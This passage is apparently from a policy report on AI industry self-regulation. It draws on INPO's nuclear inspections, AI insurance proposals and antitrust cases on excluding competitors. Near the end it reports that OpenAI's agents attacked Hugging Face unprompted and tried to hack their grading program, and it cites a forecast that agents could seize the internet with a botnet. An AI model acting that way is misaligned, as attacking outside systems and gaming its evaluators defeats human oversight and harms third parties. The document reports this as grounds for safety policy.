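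This threat gives careful companies a reason to keep a careless one as a member. Suppose 25 companies each have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and a 26th has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one accident is about 3.4%. If the 25 expel the 26th, the chance is still 3.4%, and they can no longer inspect its plant. If they bring it up to their own standard instead, the chance falls to 2.6%. Expulsion would help only if it stopped the company from running its reactor, or if the public blamed the expelled company alone.

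But as the chemical industry's weak results suggest, a company can ignore its peers if it knows they won't expel it. INPO needed another way to pressure members.

### Inspections and grades

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing the report. They also watched the operators handle emergencies in a simulator.

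INPO then graded the site on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot, and others might offer to lend staff. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not name the rest. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4.

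INPO was expensive to run. It had about 400 employees, matched industry pay, and had a budget of $99 million in 2010. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue was about 3% of that.

American reactors became more reliable. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's president reported that a typical reactor had produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year to none. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Federal oversight and operators' experience also contributed, and because every operator belonged, researchers can't compare members with outsiders as they did for chemical plants.

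### Peach Bottom

The case of the Philadelphia Electric Company was a test of how far peer pressure could go. The best record of the case is a 12-page letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

In December 1984, INPO found that performance was declining at the company's Peach Bottom plant and told the chief executive and Austin, then chief operating officer. In its notes, INPO described a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor work. A year later it gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. The company's managers were so defensive when they heard the results that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter about their reaction. Pate also met privately with the chief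 executive and Austin in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power.

The NRC was also worried. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors, and according to the NRC, its executive director warned the company's chief executive about complacency. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive that November. By then, INPO had inspected again and raised the grade to a 4.

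In late 1986, the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's management what they saw, and when that achieved nothing, they told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explained that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

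In the company's own investigation, witnesses alleged that nearly every control room operator had been inattentive or asleep at some time. One described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games and rubber band fights.

Even then, management blamed the problem on bad operators. INPO told a committee of the board in August 1987 that the company's approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September it rated the plant 5 again. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked INPO, in effect, why it was listing all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December Austin resisted letting INPO see the investigation's files, and gave way only after a long telephone call from Pate.

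In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs, while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

On 29 January Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", though he accepted that senior management was fully responsible. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988), and the NRC (1988) had announced what it called the largest fine ever for a utility.

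### How much the peers achieved

The oil spill commission treated Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power, but records from the time don't support its claim that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown. According to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the NRC acted on information it had checked in its own investigation. Pate himself credited the General Electric engineers with raising the alarm. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for almost 15 months after INPO told the company about the first grade of 5.

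INPO identified the weakness in management more than two years before the shutdown order and took it to the people who could fix it, but it had no way to make them act. The NRC's milder measures, a fine and a private meeting with its chairman, also failed, and only the shutdown order cost the company enough to matter.

Once the plant had closed, INPO and the NRC could put more pressure on the company together than either could alone. The NRC could keep the reactors shut until it was satisfied, and INPO could tell the directors bluntly that their executives were at fault. The NRC recorded that the company produced a comprehensive response only in April 1988, after "considerable prodding" by the agency and other outside organisations.

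Other companies were easier to persuade. During INPO's first 15 years, some agreed to close a plant or delay its opening until they had fixed a safety problem. But those companies also knew that the NRC could intervene, so their cooperation is weak evidence that peer pressure works without a regulator.

### What the neighbours didn't know

People who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 had no way to learn that it had the industry's worst grade. INPO shows its grades to chief executives and site managers, and lets the insurer see them. It tells the NRC, but not the public, about serious problems at particular plants. When it shares a lesson from one plant with the others, it removes the plant's name.

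As with the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, secrecy encourages frankness. Executives might also fight harsh grades if the grades affected the share price. But a shared reputation gives companies a reason to hide things that the public should know. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge. The two settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

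The secrecy of INPO's grades also makes it hard for outsiders to judge its inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether taking the industry's money compromises it.

An AI body could keep technical findings confidential but publish the name of any developer that leaves a serious problem unfixed after, say, six months. Engineers could still speak freely, but confidentiality would no longer protect managers who refuse to fix problems. Under such a rule, the public would have known about the problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant by the summer of 1986.

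### The insurer's condition

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, covers decontamination, lost power and damage to reactors. It charges less for plants with good INPO grades.

NEIL also expects its customers to belong to INPO. Trout describes membership as a requirement, but the oil spill commission describes a slightly looser rule, under which a company that leaves INPO must promptly tell NEIL and show how it will get equivalent oversight. No company had tried this by 2010, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss ending the cover of any that did. Federal rules require operators to have insurance for cleaning up after an accident, or equivalent protection, so a company that lost its cover might have to close its reactors.

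This makes membership, B in the notation of the first section, worth nearly everything the plant earns, so even a small chance of losing it should outweigh the cost of complying. INPO can benefit without expelling anyone, because the insurer's condition discourages members from leaving. But the condition alone doesn't make a member listen to INPO. Philadelphia Electric had been sending NEIL its INPO reports since November 1984, at the insurer's request, and that did not prevent what followed.

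### Newcomers and a weaker regulator

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but some new companies are hesitating. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Many would-be developers are still years from producing electricity, so they may join later, especially if insurers insist.

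Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. At a conference in March, he cited the performance of operators and of INPO as a reason for confidence in the agency's changes (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). But *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026), a summary of a private meeting, warned that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence.

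Fewer federal inspections may be reasonable for plants with excellent records. But if the NRC relies on INPO to find problems, and INPO relies on the NRC to deal with companies that won't fix them, a weaker NRC makes INPO weaker too.

### Insurance for frontier AI

Trout proposes using insurance in a similar way to make AI developers more careful. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.) Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge risky ones more, refuse to cover those that lack certain safeguards, and pay for safety research.

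Trout thinks these efforts could achieve a lot in frontier AI. Developers already have a commercial reason to prevent frequent, small failures that annoy customers. They gain much less from preventing a rare catastrophe, particularly if the work lets a competitor get ahead. An insurer would have to pay for the catastrophe but wouldn't share in the profits from beating competitors.

The proposal depends on a law with several conditions:

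- The few developers at the frontier must insure against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons.
- Each policy must cover about $2 billion or more and cannot exclude those catastrophes.
- A developer cannot insure itself through a subsidiary that has no other customers.
- The insurer must have a high rating for financial strength.

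Trout also wants the law to assign liability clearly and strictly, so that a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it followed normal industry practice. If developers were liable only when they fell below normal practice, a single insurer could save money by keeping that practice lax.

Ordinary insurers would probably not offer so much cover. Trout estimates from conversations with them that a policy for a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that insurers might not sell policies above about $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and to threaten to make insurance companies set up a more expensive joint pool if the developers don't.

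The most serious objection is that insurers can't yet tell which AI companies are riskier. Trout attributes this objection to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who draw on the record of insurance against hacking. Trout replies that an insurer could set premiums by the size of a company's operations and the industries it serves, and could refuse to cover a company without basic safeguards. But a premium based on size charges a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. It might lead both to deploy models less widely, but it wouldn't reward either for making them safer. NEIL can reward good plants because INPO inspects and grades them, so an AI insurer would first need something like INPO.

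History also gives some reason for doubt. American operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and from 1975 the law made them share the cost of any very large accident, but they created INPO and NEIL only after the accident. Trout acknowledges this and argues that the shared liability was too distant, because companies would pay only after an accident, whereas a mutual collects premiums in advance. That is plausible, but the accident frightened the industry at about the same time, so it is hard to know what the premiums would have achieved alone.

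Critics also fear that private regulation would leave governments with less expertise of their own. Trout answers that private and government regulation can support each other, and that the threat of government action helps keep private regulators strict. The NRC's plans suggest that the critics' concern has some basis, since a private body's success can be used to argue for less public regulation.

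### Why AI companies are harder to unite

When INPO began, many nuclear operators had regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by teaching one in Illinois how to maintain a pump. INPO survived after some states made power producers compete, which suggests that monopoly may not be essential. But electricity is the same whoever produces it, while AI developers compete by having better models. An inspector on loan from OpenAI could learn things at Anthropic that would be worth billions.

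The oil spill commission found a similar problem with copying INPO for offshore drilling, where companies use more varied technology and guard it from competitors. An AI body could reduce the risk of leaks by using permanent inspectors and barring them from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. But it would lose some of the benefit of INPO's method, in which visiting engineers take good ideas back to their own companies.

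Safety also pays more directly in nuclear power than in AI development. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so preventing one saves the operator money. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may simply lose sales.

Bringing in every AI developer is also much harder. A reactor stays where it is and can't run without a government licence, so the industry knows who must join. A new AI developer can appear in another country and publish a model that anyone can download. An American law could require companies that sell in the United States to carry insurance, but it would have little power over a foreign developer that sells nothing there.

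Compulsory insurance would also give established developers power over new ones. Trout sees it as an advantage that a mutual's members elect its board, because this comes close to letting competing companies vote on each other's behaviour. But if the mutual were the only source of compulsory cover, it could keep a newcomer out of the market by refusing to insure it, whatever the real reason. The law should therefore let a rejected developer appeal to a public authority and give any developer that wins access to the joint pool.

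## When competitors vote on a competitor: Associated Press and the law on exclusion

American competition law limits how far a group of companies can go to exclude a newcomer. The case most like a vote on whether to admit an AI developer is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), in which newspaper publishers had a say in whether their rivals could get the Associated Press's news.

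### A vote and a bill for $1.4 million

The Associated Press (AP) was a non-profit cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. AP gave all its members the local news they sent in and the news its own staff gathered. Members could not pass AP's reports or their own routine local news to non-members. These rules bound 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, with 83% of the circulation, so a non-member could not buy such news from most of the American press.

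A newspaper that competed with no member could join easily, because AP's board could elect it without charging anything. A newspaper that did compete with a member needed that member's consent. If the member objected, the applicant had to win a majority vote of AP's members. It also had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services and let its rival buy them on the same terms. Finally, it had to pay AP 10% of all the regular assessments that members in the same city and field (morning or evening papers, for example) had paid since October 1900. In the two largest markets, the bill came to:

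| City | Morning paper | Evening paper |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $1,432,142.73 | $1,095,003.21 |
| Chicago | $416,631.90 | $595,772.31 |

The existing papers had paid about $14.3 million over four decades, since the New York morning figure was 10% of that total. They had received news in return, but a newcomer would be paying for news it never got. The trial court found that the charge was meant to compensate existing members, whose membership would be worth less once a rival had it too.

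These rules were milder than AP's earlier ones. AP had started as an Illinois company in which each member could veto a competitor's admission. After the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against it, AP reorganised in New York, where four-fifths of all members had to vote to override an objection. In 1942, after complaints had led the Justice Department to investigate, AP reduced this to a majority of those voting.

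Learned Hand, one of the trial judges, doubted that a vote of the whole membership was much fairer than a veto. Only a few members would compete with any given applicant, but the others knew that one of their own competitors might apply one day. They would therefore not feel free to judge the application on its merits.

The Supreme Court ruled against AP by five votes to three. Hugo Black, writing for the majority, thought it irrelevant that AP had no monopoly and that newspapers could buy news from other agencies. A single publisher could keep its reports to itself, but more than a thousand publishers could not agree to use their combined news to handicap rivals. Black added that such an arrangement did not become lawful "by adopting a membership device accomplishing that purpose".

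AP could still restrict membership, but members in the applicant's own city and field could no longer impose or waive conditions for admission. The by-laws also had to state that AP would ignore the effect of admission on those members' business. The trial court did not find the ban on supplying outsiders illegal by itself, but suspended it until AP had fixed its admission rules.

The Frontier Model Forum has a similar combination of rules. It limits its confidential exchange to members, and representatives of those members make up its board. Confidentiality is easy to defend on its own, but harder if the companies that benefit from it also decide which of their competitors may take part in the exchange.

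AP would have to submit its new by-laws to a court, and any newspaper it later refused could ask the court to step in. Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought this might be "a first step in the shackling of the press". Frank Murphy, in a separate dissent, objected to the government using competition law to intervene in the distribution of information. Black answered that the order didn't make anyone print anything, and that the freedom to publish did not include a freedom to combine to stop others from publishing.

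Roberts made a better point about the evidence when he noted that there had been no trial and that nobody had named a newspaper that had closed or failed to start because it lacked AP's news. The majority condemned the by-laws for what they allowed members to do, regardless of how much harm the by-laws had caused so far. An AI body with similar rules could therefore be found to violate antitrust law before it had refused anyone membership.

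### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business contract, since a company that promises goods to one buyer cannot sell them to another. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints.

Courts usually decide whether an agreement is unreasonable by the rule of reason, weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. They condemn a few kinds of agreement under the per se rule, without considering their effects or the reasons for them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives the example of AI companies that agree not to undercut each other's prices so that they can all afford safety research. A court could treat that as price fixing, which is illegal per se,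 and would then disregard the safety purpose.

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with another firm, or to deny it something it needs to compete. Courts have condemned some boycotts per se and weighed others under the rule of reason, and which boycotts receive which treatment has changed over time.

A small developer has a harder case under the rule of reason, because it has to prove that its exclusion harmed competition in the whole market, not just its own sales. That usually takes years and expert economists. The developer can bring the case itself and recover three times its losses if it wins, whereas only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the FTC Act against a company that breaks a safety pledge.

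### A safety seal and a telephone line

*Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company*, a 1961 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a firm excluded from a safety seal. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. It twice submitted the burner to the American Gas Association, which tested burners and put its seal on those it approved, but didn't get the seal. The firm alleged that the tests had no objective standards, that competitors influenced them, and that its burner was safer than some the association had approved. It also alleged that two gas utilities in the association would not supply gas to burners without the seal.

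The lower courts dismissed the case because they saw no harm to the public if one burner among many failed to sell. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that nobody would buy a burner they could not get gas for, however good it was. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, so it doesn't show that the burner was safe or that the tests were rigged.

The utilities' refusal to supply gas turned the association's opinion into exclusion. If an AI body tests a model and publishes an unfavourable result, customers can read it and decide for themselves. It would be different if the body's members also ran cloud services and agreed not to host any model without its approval. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and sell cloud computing. If the forum ever certifies models, each company should decide separately whether to host the ones that fail.

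Harold Silver lost a service he already had, the private telephone lines connecting his two Dallas securities firms to members of the New York Stock Exchange. His firms did not belong to the exchange. They traded securities that had no central marketplace, so they relied on the lines to get other dealers' latest prices immediately. The exchange temporarily approved the lines in the summer of 1958. In February 1959, without warning Silver, it ordered its members to disconnect them. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to find out why, and officials told him that the exchange never gave its reasons. According to Silver's side, one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank.

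In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court called this a group boycott that would normally be illegal per se. The exchange's members had never met to discuss Silver, but their promise on joining to obey the exchange's orders was enough to count as an agreement. An AI developer that promises to follow a forum's decisions could likewise be part of a boycott of a company it has never discussed.

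The exchange argued that federal securities law required it to police its members' dealings. The Court accepted that this duty could excuse some boycotts, but not when the exchange had refused to tell the firm what it had done wrong or listen to its answer. The exchange gave its reasons only during the lawsuit, and the Court did not consider whether they were good.

The Court said explicitly that competition law does not require a hearing for every excluded firm. Securities law might have excused the exclusion, but only if the firm had been given a hearing. An AI body with no statutory duty to police its industry doesn't have that excuse, however fair its hearings are. If Congress gave a body such a duty, the body would need to give reasons and hear the other side before excluding anyone. The Court left open what would happen if a public agency could review each decision, as the Securities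 and Exchange Commission now does for FINRA.

### An expelled stationer and a packed meeting

Losing membership may do a firm very little harm. Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops. It charged members and outsiders the same prices, but paid members a share of the profits at the end of the year. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific Stationery, which had belonged for 20 years, and gave it no notice, hearing or explanation.

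Northwest later said that Pacific had broken a rule by not reporting a change of ownership. Pacific thought the other members were punishing it for running its own wholesale business. Pacific's last annual rebate was about $10,000, on total sales of $7.6 million. If that rebate was typical, expulsion cost it about 0.13% of its sales.

An appeals court held that expelling Pacific without a hearing was illegal per se. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It reasoned that a cooperative needs to set and enforce rules, and that a rule about reporting new owners could help it judge whether members would pay their bills. Courts should therefore use the rule of reason unless the expelled firm can show that the group controls something firms need in order to compete, or that it has market power, which roughly means that it can raise prices or exclude rivals without losing much business.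 Pacific had not shown either.

The Court also said that a hearing does not make a per se illegal expulsion lawful, and that the lack of a hearing does not make an otherwise lawful expulsion illegal. But it said the expulsion would be more troubling if Northwest's real motive had been to punish a competitor, and that a court could consider that motive under the rule of reason.

Under this ruling, an AI body whose benefits are modest could expel a member for refusing an audit with fairly little risk that a court would apply the per se rule. The risk would grow if the benefits became valuable enough to make expulsion a real deterrent. Under the arithmetic in the first section, a body needs a large B, the benefit that only members get, but a large B also makes it easier for an expelled firm to argue that it can't compete without membership.

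*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a competitor's product. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical safety code that many American states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, tubing that protects a building's electrical wires, and in 1980 it asked the association to approve the material. An expert panel agreed, but the association's members still had to vote on the proposal at the annual meeting.

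Allied Tube was the country's largest maker of steel conduit. Allied and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied's recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Allied had not broken the association's rules, but a jury still found that it had unreasonably restrained trade and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before tripling. Allied then argued that because governments would adopt whatever the association decided, it had only been lobbying, which competition law generally protects. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two, because the people who had voted in the association were unelected private parties with money at stake.

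An AI body that writes safety standards can't rely on having followed its own procedures if those procedures let one company buy the result. It could limit each company to one vote, count subsidiaries and paid consultants as part of the company that pays them, and close the list of voters before it announces a proposal. The association's mistake was to let a crowd overrule its experts, who had studied the question. An AI body could require members to give technical reasons when they reject an expert panel's advice.

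### Open participation in Europe

European law puts more weight on how a body makes its decisions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors describe when an agreement on standards will normally be lawful:

- every competitor in the affected market can take part in setting the standard
- the procedure is transparent
- nobody has to comply with the standard
- everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

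The guidelines also call for objective, non-discriminatory rules on who gets a vote. A body that does not meet these conditions is not automatically breaking the law, but the Commission would then look at its actual effects. The guidelines allow smaller groups in some cases, for example when a body keeps outsiders informed and consults them as the work goes on.

They also warn that companies can harm outsiders by sharing commercially sensitive information only among themselves. The risk is greatest when the information matters a lot for competition and the group covers much of the market. A private exchange of working jailbreaks among the largest AI developers might fit that description.

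The European Court of Justice applied stricter rules to bodies that control access to a market in two sports cases decided on 21 December 2023. In the first, twelve leading football clubs had announced a new Super League in 2021, and the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA threatened to ban participating clubs and players. In the second, the International Skating Union could ban speed skaters, in some cases for life, for entering races it had not approved.

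FIFA and UEFA also organised their own competitions, so the organiser of a new event was both an applicant and a rival. The Court accepted that they could require approval for new events. But their criteria and procedures had to be transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate, and they were not. The Court did not say that FIFA and UEFA had to approve the Super League.

Pacific Stationery could not win in America just by showing that Northwest had acted without a fair procedure. In Europe, a body powerful enough to keep a rival out of the market can break the law by not having proper criteria. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't have this power today, because a developer can release a model without its approval. A certifier might gain this power if European customers or insurers refused to deal with uncertified developers.

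### Refusing an open-weight developer

Imagine an AI safety forum with six members that together sell 80% of access to advanced models. A smaller company, which lets anyone download its models, applies to join. The forum's published criteria require a safety framework, and the company hasn't written one. The members' representatives vote to reject the company's application.

An American court would probably apply the rule of reason and side with the forum. The requirement is obviously related to safety, every member has met it, and the company can meet it by writing a framework and reapplying. A European regulator would probably accept the requirement too, though it might ask why rivals had voted on the application. A change in a single fact can make the case much closer.

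**Market power.** If the six members sold only 15% of model access, the company could work with other developers or start a competing forum, so it would struggle to show that the refusal had harmed competition. At 80%, it has a much better chance of meeting the market power test from the stationers' case. But members with 80% of model sales don't necessarily hold 80% of the useful information about attacks. If independent researchers find most new jailbreaks and publish them, the forum may have little control over the information the company needs.

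**The value of the shared information.** Suppose the company has annual sales of $200 million. If the forum's warnings would save it $200,000 a year in engineers' time, its loss from exclusion is about as small, relative to its size, as Pacific Stationery's. If banks provide $60 million of its sales and will buy only from developers that receive the warnings, its position is closer to Silver's.

The forum also has more reason to be careful with more valuable warnings, since an attacker could do more with them. But a company without a safety framework may still be able to keep a secret. If the forum is worried about leaks, it should test the applicant's security. It could then share urgent warnings under a confidentiality agreement without giving the company a seat. A court applying the rule of reason would ask why the forum had not tried something like this.

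Without published criteria, the forum might tell the company only that it was "not ready". In America this would not be illegal in itself, but it would make the official reason easier to doubt. The company's lawyers would ask for the members' emails and look for a member whose own framework was no better. In Europe, a forum that controlled access to the market could be found to have broken competition law simply because its criteria were unpublished.

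Published criteria can also be unfair. A forum might require every member to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. No developer can do that once people have downloaded the weights, so the rule would exclude all open-weight developers without mentioning them. The forum would need to show that withdrawal prevents harm that testing before release cannot. That may be true of the most dangerous models, but probably not of every model an open-weight company might release.

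Keeping the applicant's closest competitor out of the admission decision would not be enough, for the reason Hand gave about AP's members. AI companies also own parts of each other. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so a member whose products don't compete with the applicant's may still have money in one of the applicant's rivals.

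An independent panel would be better, because a refusal from people with nothing to gain is much easier to justify than one from the applicant's competitors. The Sherman Act would still apply to the forum, since the members would have agreed to follow the panel's decisions, as the stock exchange's members had done. The members shouldn't be able to replace the panel when they dislike a decision.

American competition law does not require a forum to offer **an appeal**, and offering one would not make an otherwise illegal refusal legal. An appeal could still correct a mistaken refusal before the company lost its customers. In the skating case, skaters could challenge the union's decisions only through arbitration in Switzerland, where no court would check that the arbitrators had applied European competition law. The European court thought this made the violation worse. A forum should therefore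 offer a quick appeal without asking applicants to give up their right to sue.

The Frontier Model Forum has published its membership criteria but not who votes on applications or whether applicants can appeal. It could easily fix this by letting an independent panel decide disputed cases and by adopting the rule a court imposed on AP, under which admission decisions can't consider the effect on members' business.

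### Missing guidance

American companies have little official guidance on any of this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to AI Central, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one after the comment period closed in May.

Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the uncertainty may deter companies from cooperating even where a court would probably allow it. Felstead proposes new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. Congress could also extend existing laws that protect joint research and the sharing of information about cyber threats, and decide how to treat agreements to pause development. In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which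 officials say how they would apply the law to a particular plan.

These proposals mainly address what companies may do together, and most would help. But a law that protected sharing among members without addressing admission might encourage large developers to share with each other and refuse everyone else. Congress could prevent this by protecting only groups that admit any company meeting published safety and security criteria. A forum could also include its admission rules when it asks for a business review.

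The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has suggested that the new guidelines protect research collaborations whose members have up to 25% of the market, according to AI Central. A forum that included most of the leading developers would exceed that limit, so its lawyers would still have to rely on cases such as Associated Press and Northwest Wholesale Stationers.

### Project Glasswing

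In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Participants also share technical information and good practice with each other.

ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, argued that month that the programme might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. According to AI Central, it also pointed out that AI companies have exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting their models. A security company with access to Mythos Preview could offer its customers a better inspection than a competitor without it. If Anthropic's description of the model's abilities was accurate, the competitor could not get a comparable model elsewhere.

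Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its skill at hacking. A model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a limited release gives defenders time to fix them. This reason is stronger the further the model is ahead of the tools attackers already have. If the lead is small, the restriction protects the public less, but companies left out of the programme also lose less.

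Much of the legal question depends on who chose the participants. A company acting alone can generally choose its customers, as the Supreme Court has recognised since 1919. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a decision that Anthropic made by itself. Section 2 does cover companies acting alone, but only if they have a monopoly or are trying to get one, and Anthropic has strong competitors.

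Anthropic's contracts with participants are agreements, so Section 1 still covers them. But a contract between a supplier and a customer is very different from a pact among rivals, and a court would normally judge it by the rule of reason. Anthropic could point to the security benefits and to how short the restriction was. It launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, about two months later. However, that model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If those requests included legitimate security work, a company outside the programme could still have been at a disadvantage.

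The programme would look more like AP if participants had a say in who else could join. Suppose two security companies in the programme threatened to leave if Anthropic admitted a third, and Anthropic agreed to keep the third out. The decision would no longer be Anthropic's alone, and the excluded company could argue that its competitors had organised a boycott through their supplier. AI Central describes the programme as a consortium with exclusive access but does not report that participants voted on newcomers or agreed to exclude anyone, and without such evidence the boycott argument is weak.

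The information participants exchange needs scrutiny because some of them may compete with each other. They could easily defend sharing details of a software flaw so that everyone can repair it, but not sharing product plans or prices, even if they called it security work. Participants should also report a flaw to whoever maintains the affected software, even if that organisation has no access to the model. That would protect the public and give excluded companies less to complain about.

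## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development together

Competition law also limits the restrictions rivals may agree to place on themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading AI companies slow development together, and asked the American government to help make that legal.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. And in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an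 AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he didn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. The exact date affects only how urgent the case for slowing down is.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. He was not asking them to stop training models. He thought the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

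### Three steps

The first step is to place outside evaluators inside each company with employee-level access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks this way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step regardless of what its competitors did.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes one possible form, a series of checkpoints. For example, if a model can break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass safety tests before going further. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to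 improve AI.

The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

### Who agreed, and to what

The idea had support inside the companies before Amodei adopted it. In July, some of their staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they reasoned that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so they wanted government-backed rules that applied to everyone at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said after the Hugging Face attack that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

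Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay within 48 hours, but *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) described them as endorsing "variations" of the proposal. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

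These first supporters differed from the members of the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceXAI backed the essay but doesn't belong to the forum, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are members but were not among the first to back the essay.

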